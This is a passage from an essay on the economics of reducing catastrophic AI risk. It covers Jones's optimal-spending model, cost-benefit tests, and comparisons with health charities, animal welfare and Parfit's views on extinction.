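Ord also pointed out that officials usually disapprove of basing large funding decisions on speculative estimates. Thornley accepted that this was a major problem, but replied that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Bias is hard to rule out when the people making the estimates favour the spending. Choosing programmes by their estimated benefits adds another bias, because the programmes that look best tend to have overestimated benefits. Requiring a benefit-cost ratio well above 1 would be a sensible precaution, and the AI portion meets that requirement if it removes anything like 0.02 points.

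### Jones's model of optimal spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a country should spend on lowering the risk, instead of whether one programme passes. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his model, a typical person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. After T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as safety spending rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

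u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three things:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

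The best share of income to spend on safety depends on the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. The value of life is a multiple of a year's consumption, about 180 for an American life worth $10 million. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of income.

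For a full solution, Jones has to specify how the risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the removable risk that is left, and α sets that proportion. Jones chooses α by assuming that spending a full year's GDP on safety would remove a given share of the removable risk.

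| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value placed on future generations | Zero | Zero |

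Under the baseline assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States that is about $4.4 trillion a year, roughly 100 times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's whole package. Halving the value assigned to a life lowers the best level of spending to 8.3% of GDP. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level would be 5.9%.

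Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Those percentages depend on the ranges he picked, so they don't mean there is a one-third chance that safety spending is worthless.

However, Jones's baseline result seems inconsistent with his own inputs. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income. By his figures, eliminating all of the removable risk is worth only about 0.6 years' income, and the spending eliminates just two-thirds of that risk. The likely cause is that the equation includes ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. The same equation produced the 8.1% average and the result Leigh cited, that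 spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile.

These figures come from a March 2025 draft. Jones later published the paper under the title *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) as a chapter in the National Bureau of Economic Research's volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and the chapter's figures may differ. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact right amount to spend.

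### Adapting the model to a disaster with survivors

Jones started from the Covid-19 pandemic, a disaster that most people survived. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed 30% of people would expose each person to the same risk. Jones grants that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the ideal amount.

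Jones's equation also applies to a partial catastrophe if the risk is multiplied by the share of people who die. A 1% chance that half of humanity dies gives each person a 0.5% chance of dying, and his answer for a 0.5% risk is 8.3% of GDP. This method assumes survivors lose nothing, so it understates the harm.

In the draft's accounting, the best amount to spend falls to zero for smaller death tolls, because even the first dollar returns less than a dollar. The first dollar returns $4.23 when spent against extinction, but 42 cents when spent against a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of people. It breaks even if the catastrophe would kill about 24% of people. A billion deaths would be only 12% of humanity, so the best amount is zero even when the chance of a billion deaths is 1%. If the cost includes all ten years of lost consumption, the first dollar returns 42 cents even against extinction,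 and the best amount is zero whatever the death toll.

The zeros follow from the assumption in Jones's formula that the first dollar removes hardly more risk than the billionth, so they don't show that safety spending is useless. At his baseline, the first spending costs more than $50 trillion per percentage point of risk removed, over six times the highest published price. People have spent little on AI safety so far, so some much cheaper measures are probably still available.

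Suppose instead that early spending costs $800 billion per percentage point of risk reduction, as in Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate for their whole package. The first dollar would then return about $28 if the catastrophe were extinction, and more than $3 if it killed a billion people. The table gives the best share of income to spend each year for ten years, assuming a 1% chance of catastrophe.

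| Share of people who die | Draft equation | Ten years' costs counted | Ten years' costs counted, with cheaper early measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8% | 0 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 12% (a billion people) | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

The last column is probably the most useful, although its price per point comes from a package that mostly pays for pandemic defences. On those assumptions, a country should spend far less than Jones's headline figure but far more than the United States spends now. The death toll also matters less than it did in the draft equation, because further spending achieves little once the cheap measures are in place. If AI would kill a billion people instead of everyone, the best budget falls by only a little more than half.

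### Whether values from small risks fit a large disaster

Most estimates of the value of a life come from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley stay close to that range. Their cautious package cuts each American's chance of dying by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, and the AI portion has to cut it by only about 1 in 116,000.

Jones stretches these values much further. He multiplies $10 million by 1% and concludes that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. Few people could pay that much at once, and each dollar becomes harder to give up as a person has fewer left. Jones's full solution allows for this and gives 15.8% of GDP at the baseline, while a rough version of his equation that ignores it gives 40%. Stretching the values this far is a good reason to distrust answers that involve a large share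 of national income, but it hardly affects the result for a $10 billion programme.

The value of preventing a death may also depend on how the person would die. Shulman and Thornley note that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. They think the same applies to starving in a nuclear winter or dying in an engineered pandemic.

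Neither calculation counts the harm to people who survive a partial catastrophe. A person who survives an event that kills 4 billion others would probably lose family, income and medical care. Leigh cites work by the economists Martin and Pindyck, who found that disasters can do much more harm than the expected fall in consumption suggests, especially when lost lives are counted as well as lost output. Extinction leaves no survivors, so the omission makes partial catastrophes in particular look less bad than they are.

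### Smaller and poorer countries, and deaths abroad

A national cost-benefit test gives a different answer in each country. Ord calculated that the $400 billion package would fail in the United Kingdom by a factor of about 25, because the country has a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life at about £2 million, which he took to be a fifth of the American figure. On the cautious inputs, the package would fail by a factor of about eight. The British figure is about $2.6 million, more than a third of the $7 million that Shulman and Thornley use, so the package would be worth roughly $50 billion to British people.

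The AI portion does better. The British government could justify paying the whole $10 billion if the spending cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, as the running example assumes.

The test is harder to pass and to defend in poorer countries because the value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford to pay. If it rose in exact proportion to income, a country with an average income of $2,000 would value a life at about $330,000, and one American death would count as much as 42 deaths there. An official who used national values in a worldwide calculation would treat a billion deaths in poor countries as a much smaller loss than a billion in rich ones. The running example would still pass, since a world average income of around $14,000 would put the average value of a life at about $2.3 million, more than 180 times the programme's cost per life.

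Leaving out foreigners has a larger effect than most of the other choices. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, but Shulman and Thornley's main calculation includes only the 181,500 American ones. They argue there is a case for counting the others, because saving foreigners is morally important and the Biden administration already included harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon emissions.

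Leigh calls the survival of the species a global public good. If one country pays for safety, every country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious inputs, but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

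Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes its success partly to an analysis that found the United States would gain by acting alone, and would gain more if others joined. On the cautious inputs, the United States would also gain by acting alone on a $10 billion AI programme if it cut the risk by more than 0.0015 points.

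### Ord's objection about extinction

Ord also thinks cost-benefit analysis misses part of what is bad about extinction. The method adds up individual deaths, so 8 billion deaths count as exactly twice as bad as 4 billion. He argues that under many moral views, it is especially bad to be the generation that ends humanity. Some people hold this view because of the future that would be lost. Others see humanity as a partnership going back 10,000 generations, which no generation should break. Ord sees no reason why such views should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

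Thornley agreed that some arguments of this kind are compelling, but he doubted that a government could use them to set a budget, because they don't show how much a programme must reduce the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. He and Shulman would instead include in the cost-benefit test whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-run prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges.

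Thornley is right that officials need a threshold, but his solution depends on people having thought about the question, and few have. Ord made the related point that cost-benefit arguments may sway civil servants but bore or even repel voters and politicians. The disagreement matters less for a catastrophe with survivors. The special badness of ending humanity would be an extra reason to prevent extinction, but the deaths of 4 billion people would count in full without it.

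### The much lower threshold in California law

Lawmakers have acted on the possibility of far smaller disasters. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most capable AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to another Assembly analysis.

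A catastrophe that killed billions would cause at least 20 million times as many deaths as SB 53's threshold of 50. The law's other threshold, $1 billion in damage, is fairly consistent with the first, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million. But incidents of that size could not justify a large research budget by themselves. To break even at that value, a $10 billion programme would have to prevent about 700 deaths, or 14 incidents that each killed 50 people. Rules that cost developers much less can be worthwhile even if they prevent only a few such incidents, so a legislator could reasonably vote for SB 53 without believing that AI might kill billions.

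## How the cost per life compares with other causes

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package passes the US government's test, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible probably shouldn't pay for it. The package saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each on their cautious figure, or 25 million at $16,000 each on their preferred one. The best health charities save a life for about $5,000.

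The US Department of Transportation values an American life at $14.2 million, about 2,800 times the $5,000 the charities need to save a life. The charities can still save lives cheaply because they work in places where many families can't afford protection that costs a few dollars. A donor who is free to give anywhere gives up the chance to save one of those lives for every $5,000 spent on something else.

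### What the best health charities achieve

Most comparisons use figures from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, recommends four programmes. The costs per life are averages over the grants GiveWell made from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Cost of each item | Cost per life saved |
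|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child protected | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who have babies vaccinated | $146 per infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $6 per net | $5,500 |

Saving a life costs far more than a mosquito net because most children who receive one would have survived without it. At $6 per net, $5,500 buys about 900, which GiveWell expects to prevent roughly one death. Its researchers start from trial results, local death rates and the full cost of delivery, then adjust for the unusually favourable conditions in which trials often take place and for the chance that a government would have paid for the programme anyway.

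The cost of saving a life varies from place to place. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024. In Borno, Nigeria, it cost $6 to treat a child and about $3,500 to save a life. In Togo, it cost $12 to treat a child and $6,500 to save a life.

These figures are uncertain too. GiveWell (2017) describes many of the inputs as informed guesses, and in 2011 its staff found errors in a standard reference work on global health that had made one estimate wrong by a factor of about 100. But when Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, compared its own estimates with GiveWell's in 2025, it rated GiveWell's grants only 1.11 times as cost-effective as GiveWell did. This was not a fully independent check, because Coefficient Giving has long been a major donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends. Even so, the two organisations' estimates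 differ far less than the published prices for reducing catastrophic risk, which span an 800-fold range.

The $5,000 figure also depends on how much money the charities have to spend. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects its grants to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, but it overstates the cost because the money also paid for things like family planning and research, while the count of lives covers only grants meant mainly to prevent deaths.

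The $10 billion in the running example is 23 times what GiveWell directed that year. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first, so it expects the cost of saving a life to rise as its budget grows. A donor giving a few thousand or a few million dollars can treat $5,000 as the most that safety work should cost per life saved. Spending $10 billion on GiveWell's opportunities would raise their cost per life, so a donor with that much to give could reasonably accept a higher cost per life from safety work.

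### The break-even point

At $5,000 a life, health charities would save 2 million people with $10 billion. The programme in the running example cuts the risk from AI by 1% in relative terms, which saves 800,000 expected lives. With 80 million expected deaths from AI, it would have to cut the risk by 2.5%, from 2% to 1.95%, to do as well as the charities.

relative cut needed = $10 billion ÷ ($5,000 × chance × deaths)

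| Chance of catastrophe | Cut needed if 4 billion die | Cut needed if 1 billion die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 25% | 100% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% |

If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% and it would kill a billion people, the programme has to eliminate the risk to match the charities' cost per life. If the chance is 10% and 4 billion people would die, the programme matches the charities even if its proportional reduction in the risk is half what the running example assumes.

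Saving 2 million expected lives from a catastrophe that would kill 4 billion people requires cutting its probability by 0.05 percentage points, whatever the initial probability. A donor should therefore pay at most $200 billion per percentage point. The 0.01% Fund's target price of $10 billion to $100 billion per point is below that limit, as is 80,000 Hours' old estimate of $30 billion. Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure of $800 billion is four times the limit.

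### Lewis's estimate

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) gives one of the first detailed estimates of what preventing extinction is worth to someone who counts only existing people. Lewis counted years of life instead of lives, using a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that would cut each year's risk by 1% in relative terms for $1 billion a year.

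years of life at stake = 7.6 billion × (70.5 − 38) = 247 billion

cut in one year's risk = 1% × 0.01% = 1 in a million

expected years saved = 247 billion ÷ 1 million = 247,000

By this arithmetic, saving a year of life costs about $4,000. But Lewis gave his inputs as ranges, and his model produced a mean of $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He rounds the mean to about $10,000 in his conclusion, and one reader quotes it as $9,600.

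The mean is probably too high for a donor's purposes. In the same model, spending $1 billion saves about 330,000 expected years of life, which is about $3,000 per year of life. The mean is probably higher because Lewis averaged the cost per year across many random draws, including some in which the money achieves almost nothing and the cost per year is enormous. A donor who wants to save as many expected years as possible should divide the cost by the expected years.

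Either figure is well below the $50,000 to $100,000 that US analysts would accept for a year of healthy life. Lewis concluded that reducing the risk of extinction was a good buy by the standards of rich countries' health spending, but not the best buy. If a $5,000 donation saves a child from malaria and the child lives another 60 years, each year of life costs about $83. Lewis's estimates are roughly 35 to 110 times as high. He added that people who think the risk is especially high, or that there are easier ways to reduce it, could reach a different answer without changing their ethics.

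Some readers of Lewis's post gave very different estimates. One had helped build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes giving where it does the most good, which put the cost at about £2 per year of healthy life. The model assumed a 7% existential risk by 2050 and that 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower it by one percentage point, an effect chosen only because it sounded reasonable. The same reader now thought the cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher, or £20 to £200, which is around the cost through health charities.

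Another reader thought Lewis meant a single payment of $1 billion that would lower the risk for the whole century. That would cost about $40 per year of life, half what the health charities need. Lewis replied that he meant $1 billion every year. The running example uses a single payment, which is one reason its cost is much lower than his estimate. It costs $12,500 per life, or $385 per year of life if each person saved lives another 32.5 years.

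### Rough prices for five causes

Some rough estimates from 2022 favoured work on catastrophic risk much more strongly. They count only people alive today and assume that an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them.

| Cause | Cost per life | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion ÷ (8 billion people × 10% risk × 1% cut) |
| Farm-animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as cost-effective as health charities |
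| Biological risk | $1,000 | A judgement; the published inputs give $104,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion ÷ (5 billion deaths × 40% risk × 1% cut) |
| Health charities | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate at the time |

On these numbers, AI work is 12 times as cost-effective as health charity, and nuclear work is nearly four times as cost-effective. For each risk, changing one or two inputs can reverse the result.

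The AI cost per life depends mainly on Ord's 10% risk and 80,000 Hours' guess that $100 million a year would lower it by 1%. With the running example's 2% risk and 4 billion deaths, the cost per life rises tenfold to $3,750, slightly below GiveWell's figure. With the superforecasters' 0.88% chance by 2050 and the same 4 billion deaths, it rises to about $8,500.

The calculation for biological risk began with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that spending $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, which gives $104,000 per life. They called their estimate conservative, and the $1,000 in the table assumes that the true cost is about a hundred times lower. Nearly all of the favourable result comes from that adjustment. It may be right for some projects, since screening orders for synthetic DNA is far cheaper than rebuilding the world's health systems.

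There was no estimate of how much money would reduce the risk of nuclear war, so the calculation used one adapted from biological risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed $250 billion for a 1% cut in that risk, and the calculation used a tenth of that, $25 billion. With the full $250 billion, the cost per life becomes $12,500. The 40% chance of nuclear war was also chosen from a range of 10% to 85%, and it covers nuclear war of any scale, while the toll of 5 billion deaths is for a full-scale war.

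A donor should be wary of ranking guesses alongside estimates that researchers have tested for years. GiveWell weighs the strength of the evidence as well as the estimated cost per life, and by that standard AI safety would rank below many causes with a similar estimated cost.

### What the estimates leave out

The 2022 figure for AI is an average cost per life, but a new donation funds additional work. Nobody has measured how quickly returns fall as spending grows. If the first billion dollars went to the best projects and further money achieves a tenth to a hundredth as much, the cost per life rises from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500.

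The date of the catastrophe matters a great deal on the present-people view. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 0 to 70 and everyone dies at 70. After 20 years, 71% of today's people would still be alive, and they would have 51% of the years of life that today's whole population has left now. After 50 years, the figures would be 29% and 8%. This model exaggerates how fast people die in the first decade or two, because the world has more young people than old.

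In the same model, if the danger is spread evenly over a century, an average of only about 23% of the years of life at stake today would remain at stake. That would raise the $40 per year of life from the single-payment reading of Lewis's estimate to about $170, twice the health charities' cost per year of life. If the danger is instead spread evenly between now and 2050, the average is about 70%.

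Health charities mostly save young children, while a catastrophe kills people of every age. If saving a child adds 60 years of life and saving a catastrophe victim adds 32.5, the break-even cut in the running example rises from 2.5% to 4.6%. Adding the 70% correction for ageing raises it to 6.6%.

Lewis's 32.5 years is probably too low. He subtracted the average age from the life expectancy, which implies that a 70-year-old has six months to live, but people that age can usually expect to live many more years. A higher figure would lower the break-even point again.

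The present-people view also lowers the value of health charities slightly. A donation today may pay for bed nets that last several years, and some of the children they save won't have been born at the time of the donation. If that were true of a third of the children, the break-even cut would fall from 6.6% to 4.4%.

Some philosophers reject counting years of life in this way. A reader commenting on Lewis's post raised the time-relative interest account, which holds that a death is worse when the person has stronger psychological ties to the life that is lost. A two-year-old has few such ties, so on this view saving a 20-year-old matters more, which would reduce the health charities' advantage. But adults also change over the decades, and the view gives less weight to years they would live as someone very different. Lewis thought that most people feel they are much the same person from about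 age 15, so this second effect might be small.

### Deaths short of extinction

Lewis counted only extinction. In reply, Halstead pointed out that most measures against extinction also prevent smaller catastrophes, which are much more likely. He wouldn't have been surprised if counting them made the work ten times as valuable.

The table gives a rough check based on the superforecasters' median forecasts from 2022. It uses assumed death tolls of 8 billion for extinction and either 800 million (the minimum in the forecasting question) or 2 billion for a catastrophe with survivors. It does not account for ageing.

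| Danger, by 2100 | Expected deaths from extinction | With survivors, 800 million die | With survivors, 2 billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 million | 14 million | 35 million |
| Nuclear war | 6 million | 31 million | 79 million |

Halstead's guess looks about right for nuclear war, where including disasters with survivors multiplies the expected deaths by 6 to 14. For AI, including them multiplies the expected deaths by 1.5 to 2.2, because the superforecasters gave extinction a larger share of the danger. An estimate of AI risk that leaves out disasters with survivors is therefore too low, but correcting it wouldn't close a gap of 35 to 1.

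Whether AI or nuclear war has more expected deaths depends on which toll in the table is used. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely, but at the lower toll AI has slightly more expected deaths, 44 million against 37 million, because extinction would kill so many more people. At the higher toll, nuclear war has more.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

A donor worried about partial catastrophes might prefer to fund work on pandemics or nuclear war directly. Metaculus forecasts imply a 7.6% chance of an engineered plague, which comes to about 61 million expected deaths if the plague kills a minimum of 800 million people. That is more than the superforecasters' figure for AI with the same minimum toll, although different people made the two forecasts.

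The size of the danger is a poor guide to how much good the next dollar would do. If $250 billion spent on health systems cut that 7.6% by a twentieth, it would save about 3 million expected lives at $82,000 each. This estimate leaves out the benefit of treating ordinary diseases, which health systems do every day. Still, a donor who wants to save lives cheaply should look for something narrower than health systems.

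If lone attackers with AI's help cause an estimated 12,000 extra deaths a year, then at $5,000 a life, a donor could justify spending up to $60 million a year on safeguards that prevented all of those deaths. One good screening scheme might cost less than that. The safeguards could be worth much more if they also stopped a few larger attacks.

The cost of preparing to feed survivors of a nuclear war may be easier to estimate than the cost of preventing one. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a war that would starve 1 billion people. Plans that reduced the famine deaths by 1% would save 400,000 expected lives. If the plans cost $2 billion, that would be $5,000 per life, which would match a health charity. In the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, the same 1% reduction would save over five times as many people. Research into emergency crops and a government plan for distributing food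 could cost much less than $2 billion, but it is hard to know whether the plans would work while governments were collapsing.

Governments have spent far less on AI safety than on health security, so if returns diminish, the next dollar spent on AI safety may achieve more. However, researchers don't yet know how to make a very capable AI system safe, whereas they already know how to make a vaccine or stockpile food. Some AI safeguards also count as pandemic work, so a donor doesn't always have to choose between the two.

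### Farm animals

One of Lewis's readers cited an estimate that $9,600 donated to animal welfare charities could spare more than 100,000 animals from factory farming. The estimate comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities roughly as GiveWell assesses charities that help people. By that estimate, the $5,000 that saves a child would spare about 52,000 animals.

The comparison depends on the moral weight of an animal, which is how much its welfare counts next to a human's. If the animals are meat chickens that live for 40 days, sparing 52,000 of them prevents about 5,700 years of life on a factory farm, while saving the child adds 60 years of human life. The two are equally valuable if preventing a year of a farmed chicken's life is worth about 1/95 as much as adding a year of human life.

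Someone who thinks chickens matter more than that should prefer helping them to funding the health charity, and should prefer it to the AI programme by a wider margin, but someone who gives them a thousandth of a human's weight should not. The 2022 figure of $450 is based on one weight, and other defensible weights would make it many times higher or lower. Research on what chickens feel could narrow the range, but people would still disagree about how much those feelings should count.

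On a view that counts only people, none of this has value. Most of the work would have little value even on a view that also counted animals alive today, because the reforms mainly benefit later flocks and the chickens now on farms will be dead within weeks or months.

Giving animals a lot of weight also raises a problem for anyone who wants to prevent catastrophes. One of Lewis's readers argued that if farmed and wild animals mostly have bad lives, a disaster that ended those lives might do more good than harm. Lewis replied that some essays suggest farming reduces the total number of animals by destroying wild habitat, so human extinction might leave more animals suffering. He thought even the direction of the effect was very uncertain. The effects of halving the human population instead of ending it would be harder still to predict.

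### Newer estimates and the choice of a career

Nobody regularly publishes costs per life for AI safety the way GiveWell does for health. In *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, a 2025 discussion, one respondent said no and knew of only one similar effort, a set of cost-effectiveness models that Nuño Sempere made in 2021.

In the most detailed recent comparison, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that a new AI safety researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The student assumed that each doubling of the research done so far cuts AI risk by 5%, and that a researcher has a 30% chance of adding work that no equally good person would otherwise have done.

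The figure of $5.1 million a year counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, so it is little use on the present-people view. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today lowers it to about $450,000 a year, and assuming that half of them would die lowers it to about $225,000. Few people could donate that much, so on these inputs research would still be the better choice for most people able to do it.

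The inputs are unreliable, however. The student attributed a 0.75% risk of catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group replied that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Using that figure would make the career look far better, but the student also assumed, without any measurement, that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 5%. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

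The model also discounts health donations by about a quarter, partly because advanced AI might soon cure the diseases anyway. That reason makes sense for a donation in 2035, but not for one that would save a child from dying of malaria next year, since a cure in 2033 would come too late for that child.

The answer is more modest in the running example. If a year of research costs $200,000, including computing and support, the $10 billion pays for 50,000 years of work. Each year saves 16 expected lives, as many as an $80,000 donation to a health charity. If there is only a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job, taking it saves about five expected lives a year, equivalent to a $24,000 donation. A well-paid engineer who would otherwise give $50,000 a year to malaria charities should then stay in engineering, but someone with unusual talent for the research, or who would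 otherwise give very little, would do more good by switching.

The best cause for a person's donations can therefore differ from the best cause for their career. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that applications are growing by 80% a year while the number of people working in research grows by 25%. If the field lacks experienced researchers, money alone won't quickly produce them, and a person who already has the skills may be worth far more to the field than their salary. If it lacks jobs, another applicant adds little, and a donor who pays for a new position may achieve more.

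## What extinction adds to the loss of billions

For a donor who counts only people alive today, extinction means about 8.2 billion deaths. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of the loss, because survivors of a lesser catastrophe can have descendants and rebuild, and extinction rules that out. If they are right, a small cut in the chance of extinction could be worth more than a large cut in the chance that AI kills billions, so a donor might fund different projects.

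### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

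His reasoning rested on how long humanity could last. Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If 5,000 years of civilization and the next billion years made up a single day, civilization so far would have lasted less than half a second.

Parfit described two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the total amount of happiness, and extinction would prevent nearly all the happiness that people could ever have. Others care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and expect the greatest achievements in all three to come in future centuries. He thought ethics had the most room for progress, because few people had studied it without relying on religion until about 1960.

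On the present-people view, only the deaths matter, so neither reason counts. The 99% war kills about 8.1 billion people and extinction kills another 82 million, so the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the 99% war and extinction. But that ratio depends on how many people the smaller catastrophe kills.

| Catastrophe with survivors | People killed | Extra deaths if everyone dies |
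|---|---|---|
| Kills 99% | 8.1 billion | 0.08 billion |
| Kills 80% | 6.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Running example | 4 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Smallest partial catastrophe | 1 billion | 7.2 billion |

Even someone who ignores future generations should therefore think extinction is about twice as bad as the catastrophe in the running example, and eight times as bad as one that kills a billion people.

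Once future people count, the comparison depends on whether survivors recover:

loss from the 99% war = 8.1 billion deaths + (chance of no recovery × future lives)

extra loss from extinction = 82 million deaths + (chance of recovery × future lives)

Suppose 10^16 people could live in the future, as Bostrom estimated. If survivors have a 90% chance of recovering, the expected loss from a war that kills 99% of people is 10^15 future lives, and extinction adds another 9 × 10^15, or nine times as many. With a 99% chance of recovery, extinction's extra loss is 99 times the loss from the war, and with a 50% chance the two are about equal. So Parfit's ranking holds only if survivors have a better than even chance of recovering, and his "very much greater" holds only if recovery is close to certain.

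A person can reach his conclusion without valuing future lives as much as present ones. If each of those 10^16 lives counted for only a millionth as much as a present life, together they would still outweigh everyone alive today. Thorstad's objection applies here, since the expected number of lives could be far smaller than 10^16 if humanity has to survive millions of dangerous centuries for all those people to exist.

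### How ordinary people compare the losses

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

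Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences. In a fourth, the future would be very long and free of war, crime and sadness if anyone survived. The table gives the share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

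| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. The victims are less prominent in the zebra and sterility versions, and more people saw extinction as uniquely bad in those versions, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

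A person who only counted deaths would also give these answers to the basic question, since 80% is four times 20%. Participants may reasonably have doubted that humanity would recover after losing 80% of its people. Recovery was certain in the version with the wonderful future, so part of the increase may come from removing that doubt rather than from the better future, and it is hard to tell how much.

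People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. Careful thought might lead people towards Parfit's view, but a correlation can't establish that. The experiments do show that most people see the deaths of billions as most of the disaster, without needing a theory about future generations.

Newer surveys suggest that thinking about extinction doesn't easily change people's priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which about two-thirds of Americans said extinction within a century would be bad. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare,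 poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century but thought it would have to be 30% to deserve top priority. A 30% chance is about 2.5 billion expected deaths. Coleman and colleagues gave people a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences, but it didn't change how they ranked extinction against other issues. They didn't ask people to compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves survivors, so the 2019 experiments are still the more useful evidence on Parfit's question.

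### Whether survivors would recover

Very few researchers have studied how survivors would cope after a global collapse. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for the subject, and Rodriguez may have spent more time on it than anyone else. MacAskill guided her research, and much of the case for recovery depends on her judgement.

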